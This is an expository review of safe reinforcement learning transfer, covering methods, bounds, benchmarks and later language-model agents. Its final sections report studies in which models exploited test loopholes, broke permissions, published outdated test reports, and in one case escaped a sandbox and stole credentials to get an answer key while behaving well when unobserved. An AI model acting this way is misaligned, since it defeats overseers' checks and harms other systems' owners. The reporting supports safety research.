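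They prove that if these updates leave a policy and multiplier unchanged, the pair solves the constrained problem. The proof's assumptions include finding the best policy exactly at every update. In practice the agent can only run the updates on its pretraining tasks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety in a new task.

The simplest test is a "dark" room, a 9-by-9 grid with, for example, 25 obstacles. The agent perceives only its own position, and each step onto an obstacle costs 1. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during pretraining and mostly near the edges in the tests. Moeini and colleagues chose this arrangement because earlier studies scattered their goals over the whole map, so an agent could reach a new goal by interpolating between old ones. They built a similar test with simulated point and car robots. Two running robots had to adapt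 to target speeds left out of pretraining, which is easier because the new speeds lay within the old range.

In every environment, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the agent completed more episodes. A policy trained to imitate the learning histories of a Lagrangian agent did fairly well in the dark room, but its cost rose over episodes on a four-legged robot. SafeMeta, a meta-learning method designed to be safe throughout adaptation, did not reduce its violations in these tests even though it could update its weights. Moeini and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

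The agent becomes safer over successive episodes by learning from its collisions. Obstacles cover 31 per cent of the squares in the dark room, and the agent finds out where they are by stepping on them. Pretraining can teach it to explore carefully and use the record of past collisions. That is enough if a few collisions are acceptable, but not for a drone that would be destroyed by its first crash.

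The policy also receives its remaining budget as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution at test time. Moeini and colleagues varied the budget from 1 to 10 in the dark room and from 10 to 50 with the simulated point and car. Larger budgets led to higher returns, and the highest cost in any episode stayed close to the requested limit. The competing methods did not respond to the budget as consistently.

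### A new budget without retraining

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), addresses only changes in the budget. A delivery robot might need a tight budget in a crowded street and a looser one in an empty warehouse. Training a separate policy for every budget would require a lot of data, so their method, CCPO, trains one policy that takes the budget $d$ as an input.

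Simply adding $d$ to the state doesn't give the policy much to learn from if the data come from only a few budgets. CCPO first learns critics of the form

$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(d)$$

The features $\psi$ describe the state and action, and $z$ describes the effect of the budget. If $z$ changes smoothly with the budget, the critics can estimate returns and costs for budgets between those in the data. CCPO then uses convex optimisation to calculate the best action probabilities for many budgets, and trains the policy to reproduce them. The policy can thus learn to act with a budget of 30 even though no agent has collected data with that budget.

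Yao and colleagues collected data with budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and tested every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. The table gives the average cost above the budget for the ten budgets absent from the data. The two alternatives are a Lagrangian soft actor-critic with the budget as an extra input, and a weighted mix of two policies trained for fixed budgets.

| Task | CCPO | Budget as extra input | Mix of two policies |
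|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Car, circling | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Drone, circling | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Drone, running | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Ant, running | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.03 |

CCPO was safer than the mix of policies in four of the five tasks. The exception was the four-legged Ant, where the mix was almost perfectly safe but earned about 8 per cent less reward than CCPO. On the circling drone, a mix based on a different algorithm was also safer than CCPO, with an excess of 0.2, but it earned little more than half as much reward.

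These averages combine strict and loose budgets. An excess of 3.3 is small for a budget of 70, but it is a third of a budget of 10. The lowest budget tested was 10, so the tests don't show what the policy would do if the user allowed no violations.

A new budget doesn't change which events have a cost. If the cart was pretrained with a cost for time spent near the ends of its track, CCPO could reduce that time from 60 steps to 30, but no budget would make the cart avoid a barrier that had no cost in pretraining.

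### Which changes the experiments covered

The table compares the methods by the four kinds of task change. Each entry describes only what researchers tested, though some methods apply more broadly in theory.

| Method | Reward or goal | Starting states or layout | Dynamics | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPL | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: wrong buttons stop being a danger |
| Action priors | Yes | Prediction error only | No | No |
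| Instinct networks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Successor features | Yes | No | No | No |
| CARL | No | No | Yes | Partly: a wider car hits things sooner |
| SCARED | Yes | Yes | No | Budget only |
| CCPO | No | No | No | Budget only |

Of the seven, only CARL changed the dynamics in its tests, and it kept the task the same. A robot that leaves its simulator for a new job faces different physics and a different goal at once. The two changes can make each other worse, because a new goal takes the robot into states where errors about the physics may be larger.

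A designer also can't rank the methods by their failure counts, because the experiments measured failure differently. The instinct experiments measured collisions over a whole training run, SCARED's measured the cost of each episode, and CCPO's measured only the cost above a budget after training. Mani and colleagues come closest to separating what was transferred from what was learned afterwards, because they ran the same algorithm with the old network frozen, with it fine-tuned, and without it.

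## Testing whether safety has transferred

A designer can partly determine whether safety has transferred before running any tests. If a new task changes only the reward, a frozen policy's expected cost stays exactly the same. This is the simplest case of the theorem behind SaGui.

A policy trained on the new reward has its own expected cost, so it isn't automatically as safe as the pretrained policy. Filters and switching rules can protect it, but their guarantees depend on conditions such as SQRL's assumption that pretraining covered every state and action in the new task.

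### How much a change in dynamics can raise the cost

Even a frozen policy's cost can change if the dynamics change. The simulation lemma limits this change using the *total variation distance* between the source and target dynamics, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any next-step outcome under the two dynamics. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If $\epsilon = 0.001$, the probability of any outcome of a push changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

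Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove the lemma for rewards, and the same steps work for costs between 0 and $C$. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted cost from state $s$ in the target task, and $\hat{V}(s)$ its expected cost in the source task. Each equals the cost now plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state. The cost now is the same in both tasks, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

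$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\big] + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big]\Big)$$

where $P$ is the target dynamics and $\hat{P}$ the source dynamics. The first term is the gap at the next state, discounted by one step. The second is the effect of the changed dynamics on this step alone. Since $\hat{V}$ lies between 0 and $C/(1-\gamma)$, moving a share $\epsilon$ of the probability from the best states to the worst changes its average by at most $\epsilon C/(1-\gamma)$. If $D$ is the largest gap in any state, then

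$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\, C}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\, C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because a change at one step can affect all later costs, and the other because the dynamics can differ at every step.

The bound grows quickly with the horizon. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $C = 1$.

| Discount factor | Highest possible cost | Simulation lemma | Tightest possible bound |
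|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy with an expected cost of 1 in the simulator could have an expected cost of 10.9 in the new task. If the budget is 5, the lemma can't show that the policy is still safe, even though the dynamics have barely changed.

The last column comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They point out that the usual proof counts some of the same probability as going wrong more than once. They instead track how much probability the two tasks still share, which is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

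$$D \le C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}\right)$$

Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of tasks that reaches this limit. In the cart example, suppose the cart balances forever in the simulator, but in the new task it has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of getting stuck in a state that costs 1 per step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected cost rises from 0 to 9.0. A better proof therefore could not remove the weakness at long horizons without further assumptions.

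The same reasoning applies when a fall incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. Over 500 steps, the two tasks' probability distributions over episodes overlap by at least $0.999^{500}$, or 61 per cent. The chance of falling can therefore rise by up to 39 percentage points, so a cart that falls in 5 per cent of episodes in one task could fall in as many as 44 per cent in the other.

In practice, a designer rarely knows $\epsilon$, and for some machines it is useless. The standard cart's physics are deterministic, so if its pole becomes 1 per cent heavier, the same push is certain to lead to a slightly different state. The total variation distance is then 1, and the bound exceeds the highest possible cost. Dann and colleagues recommend distances that account for how far apart the two next states are. A bound based on such a distance also depends on how sharply the expected cost varies between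 neighbouring states, and this variation can be very sharp near the edge of the viable set.

Dann and colleagues' own version of the lemma averages the distance over the states and actions that the policy visits, instead of taking the largest. A simulator that models friction badly near the ends of the track would then matter little for a policy that stays in the middle. But they warn that training tends to exploit a simulator's errors. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to use repeatedly. So a low cost in the training simulator is weak evidence of safety, and the designer needs to measure the cost somewhere else.

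### Measuring transfer on a pair of learning curves

Suppose two versions of the cart learn to reach marks on the track, one from scratch and the other with a pretrained safety policy. The budget allows 5 failures per 100 episodes. The numbers below are invented, and each is the average of five runs.

| Episodes | Failures, from scratch | Failures, with transfer | Goals reached, from scratch | Goals reached, with transfer |
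|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 60 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 101–200 | 30 | 6 | 25 | 45 |
| 201–300 | 12 | 4 | 55 | 60 |
| 301–400 | 4 | 3 | 80 | 70 |
| 401–500 | 3 | 4 | 90 | 72 |

The most direct measure is the number of failures during learning, which is 109 from scratch and 25 with transfer.

Yang and colleagues define two further measures of safety. The *safety jump-start* is how much closer to the budget the agent begins because of what it learned in the source task. Here it is 60 − 8 = 52 failures per 100 episodes. Starting below the budget counts the same as starting at it, so if the transferred agent had begun with 3 failures, its jump-start would be 60 − 5 = 55 rather than 57. The difference in *time to safety* is how much sooner the transferred agent gets within its budget. It takes 200 episodes and the agent without transfer takes 300, so the difference is 100 episodes.

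For reward, Yang and colleagues use the corresponding pair of measures, the initial gain in return and the time saved in reaching the best return. They apply these only to methods that stay within the budget throughout learning, since an agent may learn faster because it takes more risks. Neither agent in the example does so, so these measures don't apply to them. The final reward still needs reporting, because a cart that never moves far from the centre would score well on every safety measure. In the example, protection lowers the final success rate from 90 to 72 per cent.

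Time to safety doesn't measure how far an agent exceeds its budget before it becomes safe. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with *cumulative violation*, the average amount by which the cost exceeds the budget during training, divided by the budget. When the agent trains from scratch, the excesses are 55, 25, 7, 0 and 0, which average 17.4, or 3.5 times the budget. With transfer, they are 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.8, or 0.16 times the budget.

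All these figures are averages over runs, so they can obscure a single very unsafe run. Suppose the five transferred runs had 4, 6, 7, 8 and 100 failures, which average to the 25 in the table, and the worst run had 28, 22, 17, 14 and 19 failures in the five blocks. That run would never have been within the budget, although the average curve was within it after 200 episodes. If the worst run from scratch had 114 failures, pretraining would have given almost no protection in the worst case. A designer who can deploy only one policy should look at the worst run before the average.

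### How many episodes and how many policies

If a frozen policy completes 500 test episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6 per cent. A policy that has a chance $p$ of failing in each episode has a $(1-p)^{500}$ chance of completing all 500 without a failure. This chance drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.6 per cent, so a policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests.

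With no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Episodes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails in less than 1% of episodes | 299 |
| Fails in less than 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Fails in less than 0.01% | 29,956 |

One failure in 500 episodes raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6 to about 0.9 per cent. If each episode takes ten seconds, the last row of the table requires 83 hours of testing, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a robot.

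The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and that their starting states and physics resemble those the machine will face later. Five hundred episodes that all start with the cart at the centre give no bound for a cart that starts near the end of the track. The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test. A clean record during learning comes from many different policies, so the designer should freeze the last one and test it separately.

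Episodes can also share a hidden cause of failure, as when several of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' cart runs used the same weak safety policy. A test of the pretraining method therefore has to count each policy, rather than each episode, as one sample.

Suppose a researcher pretrains four policies and none of them leads to a failure. The same formula gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$, or about 53 per cent, on the share of bad policies that this method produces. If 53 per cent were bad, four pretrained policies would all be good about 5 per cent of the time. Ten good policies reduce the upper bound to 26 per cent, and 29 bring it below 10 per cent.

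The number of policies tested matters most for claims about a method. To support a claim that a pretraining method is safe, researchers have to repeat the pretraining, and few of the studies described so far did so more than a handful of times. Someone who only wants to deploy one policy can test it for thousands of episodes and doesn't need to know how often pretraining goes wrong.

Comparisons of average performance also need several runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms and one without constraints, each with 20 random seeds on eight tasks, and measured the uncertainty in the final scores. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval was plus or minus about 90 per cent of the average. This margin fell to about 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five, after which further seeds helped less. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks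 and 30 per cent on the hardest.

Using only three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Several results in earlier sections come from three runs, including the comparison of Recovery RL with other methods on a physical robot. Small differences in those results deserve little weight, though the large ones may well be real.

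### Designing a fair test

A test of transfer needs tasks that the designer did not use in pretraining or in choosing thresholds, risk limits and other settings. It also needs a separate test for each kind of change, because a policy that copes with new goals may not cope with a heavier pole. For the cart, such a set might look like this:

| Change | Pretraining | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard cart | Standard cart, new random seeds |
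| Goal | Marks within 1 unit of the centre | Marks 1.5 to 2 units from the centre |
| Starting state | Cart within 1 unit of the centre | Cart 1.5 to 2 units from the centre |
| Dynamics | Pole of 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms | Pole of 0.3 kilograms |
| What counts as failure | Lean of more than 12 degrees | Lean of more than 10 degrees |
| Goal and dynamics | As above | Distant marks and the heavier pole together |

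The test with no change distinguishes poor pretraining from poor transfer. If the policy already fails often on the standard cart, its failures with a heavier pole are weak evidence about the effect of the added weight. The last test combines two changes, as real deployments often do. Every starting state also has to be viable under the new conditions, because otherwise even a perfect policy would fail.

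Testing several sizes of each change would be more informative than testing one. If failures rise slowly as the pole gets heavier, the designer can see where the policy stops being reliable. The result of a test with a single heavier pole depends on which weight the designer happened to pick.

The results then need at least three baselines:

- **Training from scratch.** This shows how dangerous the new task is without pretraining. It should use the same learning algorithm and the same number of interactions with the new task as the transfer method.
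- **Plain pretraining.** A single policy trains in the source task and continues with the new reward. If it is as safe as the transfer method, then the guide, filter or switching rule adds nothing.
- **The safety policy alone.** It acts in the new task and learns nothing. If it fails in 1 per cent of episodes and the protected learner in 4, most of the learner's failures come from states that it entered itself or from handovers that came too late. If it also earns as much reward as the learner, there was no need to learn.

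By including the first two baselines, Yang and colleagues found that plain pretraining didn't make their agents safer. They also distinguished the cost of the combined system, in which the guide can take over from the student, from the cost of the student alone, which they measured in 100 separate test episodes after each stage of training. This distinction matters because the combined system can look safe when the guide is in control most of the time, even if the student is dangerous without it.

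The baselines should also use code of similar quality, because beating a weak implementation of an algorithm doesn't show that a transfer method is better than the algorithm itself. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared its implementations of standard algorithms with those in other libraries. In a task where a simple robot drives to goals, the Lagrangian version of PPO had a cost of 1.5 times the limit in the paper's own library and 0.77 times the limit in another.

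Whether pretraining should count towards the total amount of training depends on what is being claimed. Yang and colleagues leave it out, arguing that one guide can serve many tasks. This is reasonable for a claim about failures, since the failures in pretraining were tolerable, but it can be misleading for a claim about speed. If pretraining takes 2 million steps and saves 300,000 in each new task, it reduces the total only when there are at least seven tasks.

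### Safety Gym and its successors

Researchers usually run such comparisons on shared simulated tasks, to test different methods against the same hazards. OpenAI released Safety Gym for this purpose in November 2019, with a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while they learn. Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators to the real world, because complications such as interaction with people are hard to simulate.

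Safety Gym has three robots, a simple point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. They move to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The cost is separate from the reward, so a researcher can keep one and change the other. This makes it easy to test a new goal, as Yang and colleagues did, but Safety Gym doesn't specify pairs of source and target tasks.

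*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is more suitable for testing changed dynamics. It can disturb the commands sent to a simulated robot, the robot's sensor readings and its inertial properties, such as mass. The disturbances are repeatable, so researchers can test every method under the same ones. It also gives access to the equations of motion and the constraints, so researchers can compare reinforcement learning with conventional control methods.

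Safety-Gymnasium is a successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite because it depended on software that nobody had maintained since 2021. They added a racing car, another four-legged robot, and tasks with speed limits, camera images, or several agents controlling parts of one body. In another set of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball while keeping certain finger joints within limits. The team tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments.

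Results from Ji and colleagues show how an average over tasks can hide unsafe behaviour. Every safe algorithm they tested kept its average cost within the limit in the speed-limit tasks. One of them, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, averaged 0.98 times the limit over six robots but 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid. The Lagrangian version of PPO had 98 per cent less cost than ordinary PPO in these tasks, and 45 per cent less reward. It still exceeded the limit in 6 out of 20 navigation tasks, where hazards and goals vary more.

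All of these figures measure policies on the task they were trained on. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and suggest moving the trained policies to physical robots as future work.

### CRAX and its tests of curriculum and transfer

CRAX, the suite by Tomilin and colleagues, makes larger tests practical. It runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor, and at its peak it is 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium. At this speed, a researcher could pretrain 29 policies instead of four.

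The suite has eight tasks, eight robot bodies and three levels of difficulty. Some tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, but most of these are harder than the originals, so scores from the two suites are not comparable. In one of the new tasks, a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, and in another, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, which again limits only the average.

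The levels are useful as held-out tests because each task changes one main property between them. In some tasks, higher levels change the layout by adding hazards. In the speed and ceiling tasks, they tighten the limit, which changes what counts as failure. The levels don't vary the robot's physics, so a designer would have to add tests with different masses or friction.

No algorithm was best in every task. The Lagrangian version of PPO was the only one to satisfy every cost limit at the two harder levels, but it earned less reward than the strongest alternatives. A version of PPO that subtracts costs from the reward was safe in 88 per cent of tasks at the easiest level and 25 per cent at the hardest. This supports Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties, because a penalty that works at one level can be too weak at another.

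CRAX also shows why a transfer test should count violations during learning. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the violations of four safe algorithms throughout training on the easiest level of a task where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit. All four finished within the violation budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. For one of them, P3O, the average excess was larger than the budget itself. P3O also learned fastest overall, so comparing final scores would make it look more suitable than it is for a machine that has to learn after deployment.

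At the easiest level of the ceiling task, even ordinary PPO with no safety constraint stayed within the limit, so avoiding violations there is not evidence that a method is safe. Researchers can detect this problem by running an unconstrained baseline, and can then tighten the limit before drawing conclusions.

Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways of preparing an agent for the hardest level. With a curriculum, a safe algorithm trained on each level in turn and kept its weights between levels. In what they call safety transfer, ordinary PPO first trained on the hardest level with no constraint, and a safe algorithm then continued from its policy. Both used the same total number of steps as direct training, including the early stages.

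| Task at the hardest level | Curriculum | Starting from an unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot driving to goals | No improvement | No improvement |
| Two-link arm reaching a target | Better for all algorithms but one | Only one algorithm stayed within the cost limit |
| Two-legged robot stepping past hazards | Better | Better |
| Humanoid under a low ceiling | Better | No benefit |

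The second column tests the reverse order, with the agent learning the task first and safety later. It doesn't test whether safety carries over, because the first policy had never learned to be safe. The reverse order helped with the two-legged robot, for which direct training had produced policies so cautious that they left much of their cost budget unused. With the arm, most algorithms couldn't make the first policy safe in the remaining steps.

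The curriculum is closer to pretraining a safe policy, because the agent had a cost limit from the start. Its mixed results fit the earlier evidence that fine-tuning made agents safer in some tasks but not in others. The kind of change between levels doesn't explain these results in any simple way, since later levels had more hazards for both the point robot and the arm, but the curriculum helped only the arm.

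A better final policy also doesn't show that the agent was safe when it first reached the hardest level. To find out, a researcher would have to count violations from the moment the agent switches to that level and compare the total with that of an agent trained on that level from scratch.

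## Safety training and transfer in language-model agents

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that use software tools to do office and programming work. In this field, "pretraining" usually means the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The source tasks discussed here come later, when a model that already reads and writes well learns to use tools by trial and error.

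### When the state is a text

A language-model agent's state is text containing its instructions, past tool calls and their results. Its action is the next piece of text it writes, which may be a tool call that edits a file, spends money or publishes a document. Failure usually means breaking an instruction or exceeding a permission.

Unlike a fallen pole, a broken rule may leave no trace in the current state. Suppose an agent must publish each program with an up-to-date test report, but it publishes one with an outdated report and replaces the report a minute later. The current state is then correct even though the agent broke the rule, so a check has to cover the whole history. Many rules also have no natural measure of how close an agent is to breaking them. An agent allowed nine requests can count how many are left, but nothing measures how close it is to relying on an expired approval.

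The limits can also change within a task. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives the example of a user who withdraws permission to use an external service and later restores it for public data only. Whether a call to the service is allowed then depends on when it is made and what data it involves. A policy has to work out the current rule from the text, because memorising which calls are safe isn't enough.

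### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Shen built tasks in which an agent can earn more by breaking a rule than by keeping it. Each task has a permitted way to reach its minimum goal. If $C$ is the set of permitted ways to carry out the task and $V(\tau)$ is the reward for carrying it out in way $\tau$, each task also satisfies

$$V_c^* = \max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) \;<\; \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau) = V_s^*$$

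In one family of tasks, the agent completes computing jobs on its own machine or through requests to an external service, and the instructions limit the number of requests. An agent that exceeds the limit gets more real work done. In another family, called Validation, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can score well by publishing an old report without fixing the software.

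To discourage violations, Shen subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward if the agent broke any rule at any point. The best permitted strategy then scores higher than the best violation exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

In one task, the agent prepares a billing program for release. Shen calculated that no permitted strategy earns more than 0.87, but found a prohibited one that earns 0.91, in which the agent makes unauthorised requests and delivers the program with outdated evidence.

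| Penalty | Best permitted strategy | Known violation | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.91 | Violation |
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.88 | Violation |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.86 | Permitted strategy |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.09 | Permitted strategy |

The penalty must exceed 0.04, and must be larger still if some undiscovered violation earns more than 0.91. Shen used a penalty of 1 throughout. Ray and colleagues criticised fixed penalties of this kind on the grounds that nobody can work out the right size in advance. Shen can because each constructed task comes with a limit on what compliance can earn, which real office work rarely does.

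Even a penalty of 1 leaves some incentive to take risks. If a strategy earns 0.91 and has a 3 per cent chance of breaking a rule, its average score is 0.88, which is still better than a safe strategy that earns 0.87. The penalty is also the same for one violation as for ten, so it gives an agent that has already broken a rule no reason to avoid breaking more.

### What the penalty taught

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters. One copy learned from the task reward alone and another from that reward with the penalty. The instructions stated every rule in both training and testing. The table gives results for the computing jobs, from 48 attempts at 24 tasks under each limit.

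| | Starting model | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, strict limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe completion, strict limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work done, generous limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking any rules. The last row shows that the penalty didn't simply teach the agent to avoid the external service. In one pair of attempts at the same task, the agent made 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the generous one, staying within both limits.

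Training on reward alone made the agent more productive and less safe, even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations. With that mix, after 128 updates, the agent committed a *profitable violation*, one that earns more than any permitted strategy, in 47 of 48 attempts at the computing jobs.

### Transfer to unfamiliar rules

The main transfer test used agents trained only on resource limits, in the computing jobs and in a budgeting task called Allocation. In the new tasks, each agent had to prepare a piece of work for release. After the work passed its checks, the owner changed the validation rule, and a later review changed the terms of approval. The work was still correct, but the agent needed a new report and a new approval before publishing it.

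Shen also tested transfer in the other direction, from Validation to Allocation, in which the agent spends money over several periods without exceeding a total. The table gives the results, with two attempts at each task.

| New task | Attempts | Measure | Starting model | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence rules | 64 | Safe completion | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
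| Changing evidence rules and permissions | 64 | Safe completion | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Approval that itself changes the rules | 48 | Safe completion | Not tested | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| Allocation, after training on Validation | 62 | Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Allocation, after training on Validation | 62 | Any violation | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |

The first result is good evidence of transfer, because all three agents did the work correctly in every attempt and differed only in whether they followed the rules. But the 36-percentage-point gap between the two trained agents overstates the penalty's benefit, because about 14 points come from the harm done by training on reward alone. The penalised agent improved on the starting model by 22 points.

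The Allocation result is weaker. On Validation itself, the penalised agent broke no rules in 48 attempts under the strict rules. On Allocation, it committed fewer profitable violations than the agent trained on reward alone (27.4 per cent against 45.2 per cent), but it broke at least one rule in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the starting model. The penalty avoided the harm caused by training on reward alone, but it did not make the agent follow the rules more often than before training.

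Each comparison uses only one trained agent of each kind. In an earlier test with 24 Allocation tasks, the penalised agent's rate of profitable violations was 16.7 percentage points lower than that of the agent trained on reward alone (95 per cent interval 4.2 to 31.3 points). That interval accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' cart policies differed greatly from one training run to another.

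Even with the penalty, the agent broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts when both evidence rules and permissions changed. When Shen rewrote the changing-evidence tasks as public-service work with the same underlying rules, the agent completed only 22 of 48 attempts safely.

The penalty was also much less effective when introduced after an agent had learned to break rules. When Shen continued training such an agent with the penalty, it still broke rules in 65 to 73 per cent of attempts on three kinds of task, compared with 90 to 96 per cent when training continued on reward alone. On the computing jobs, it broke rules in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 8 per cent for the agent that had the penalty from the start. The two tests used different sets of tasks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that developers should penalise violations before the agent learns to profit from them.

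Shen expects larger models to start out safer but did not test whether reward training would change them more or less than it changed this one.

### When cheating spreads to other tasks

It is easier to test whether a model follows a stated rule than whether it avoids harm that no rule mentions. Some evidence on unstated harm comes from studies of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers elsewhere had no access to those models or environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

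The models were given programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. In the first version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes and prohibited their use. All four models still learned to use them during reward training under most settings.

In the second version, the models learned about the loopholes from some 70,000 artificial documents rather than from the instructions. Two of the four models learned to cheat, and their behaviour varied across other tests. One run of the smallest model misbehaved in 65 per cent of responses when tested on whether it would frame a colleague, 4 per cent when tested on whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, and 2.5 and 5.5 per cent on two sets of general questions. A developer who used only the general questions would have learned little about the model's behaviour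 in the framing test.

A follow-up at Anthropic found more serious failures. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did this even though its instructions ruled out targets outside the test. The model had never made such attacks before this training.

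However, the model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader, or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. This good behaviour did not carry over to tasks that rewarded harmful actions. Qi and colleagues add that ordinary behavioural tests showed little sign of the problem.

OpenAI describes how a model's behaviour may look correct on its training tasks while the model is following something else, such as its prediction of what the grader rewards. This possibility affects how far Shen's results can be generalised. An agent could pass Shen's tests because it has learned to stay within its permissions or to avoid whatever a checker is likely to penalise. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations because every rule they check appears in the instructions.

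Anthropic acknowledged a related gap in its own testing after cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, reporting that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release checks. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted area. This is a harder test of restraint than any of Shen's tasks because an agent that follows the rules has to accept failure.

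### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to such a model, which had already learned by imitation to find and pick up household objects in simulation. The training penalised the robot for colliding with something it could no longer see, getting stuck in a corner, damaging fragile objects nearby, knocking over something precarious or touching dangerous equipment. Each instruction names only the object to find or pick up, so the robot has to avoid these harms even though the instruction doesn't mention them.

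They used the Lagrangian method, with a cost budget set at 20 per cent of the cost reached by a model trained on task reward alone. The table compares the resulting model with the reward-only model and with a model trained under a fixed penalty. Each entry gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | Reward only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% / 12.4 | 75% / 4.8 | 87% / 1.9 |
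| Pick up an object | 91% / 7.1 | 92% / 7.5 | 93% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61% / 43.4 | 45% / 18.2 | 64% / 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks was 84 per cent lower than with reward alone. The variety of the training scenes was important. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without the hazards, its cost in the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9 and its success rate fell to 65 per cent. This supports the earlier argument that pretraining has to include dangerous situations.

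Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the scenes. Success rates fell by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points on average, but safety declined more. The average safety cost rose from 1.9 to 2.9 in the first task and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second. In the third it rose to 11.1, from either 8.1 or 9.0, since the paper gives both figures. These costs are still far below those of the model trained on reward alone, even when that model is tested in familiar scenes. But calling them highly stable, as the paper does, is a stretch, because the cost in the second task, picking up an object, more than doubled.

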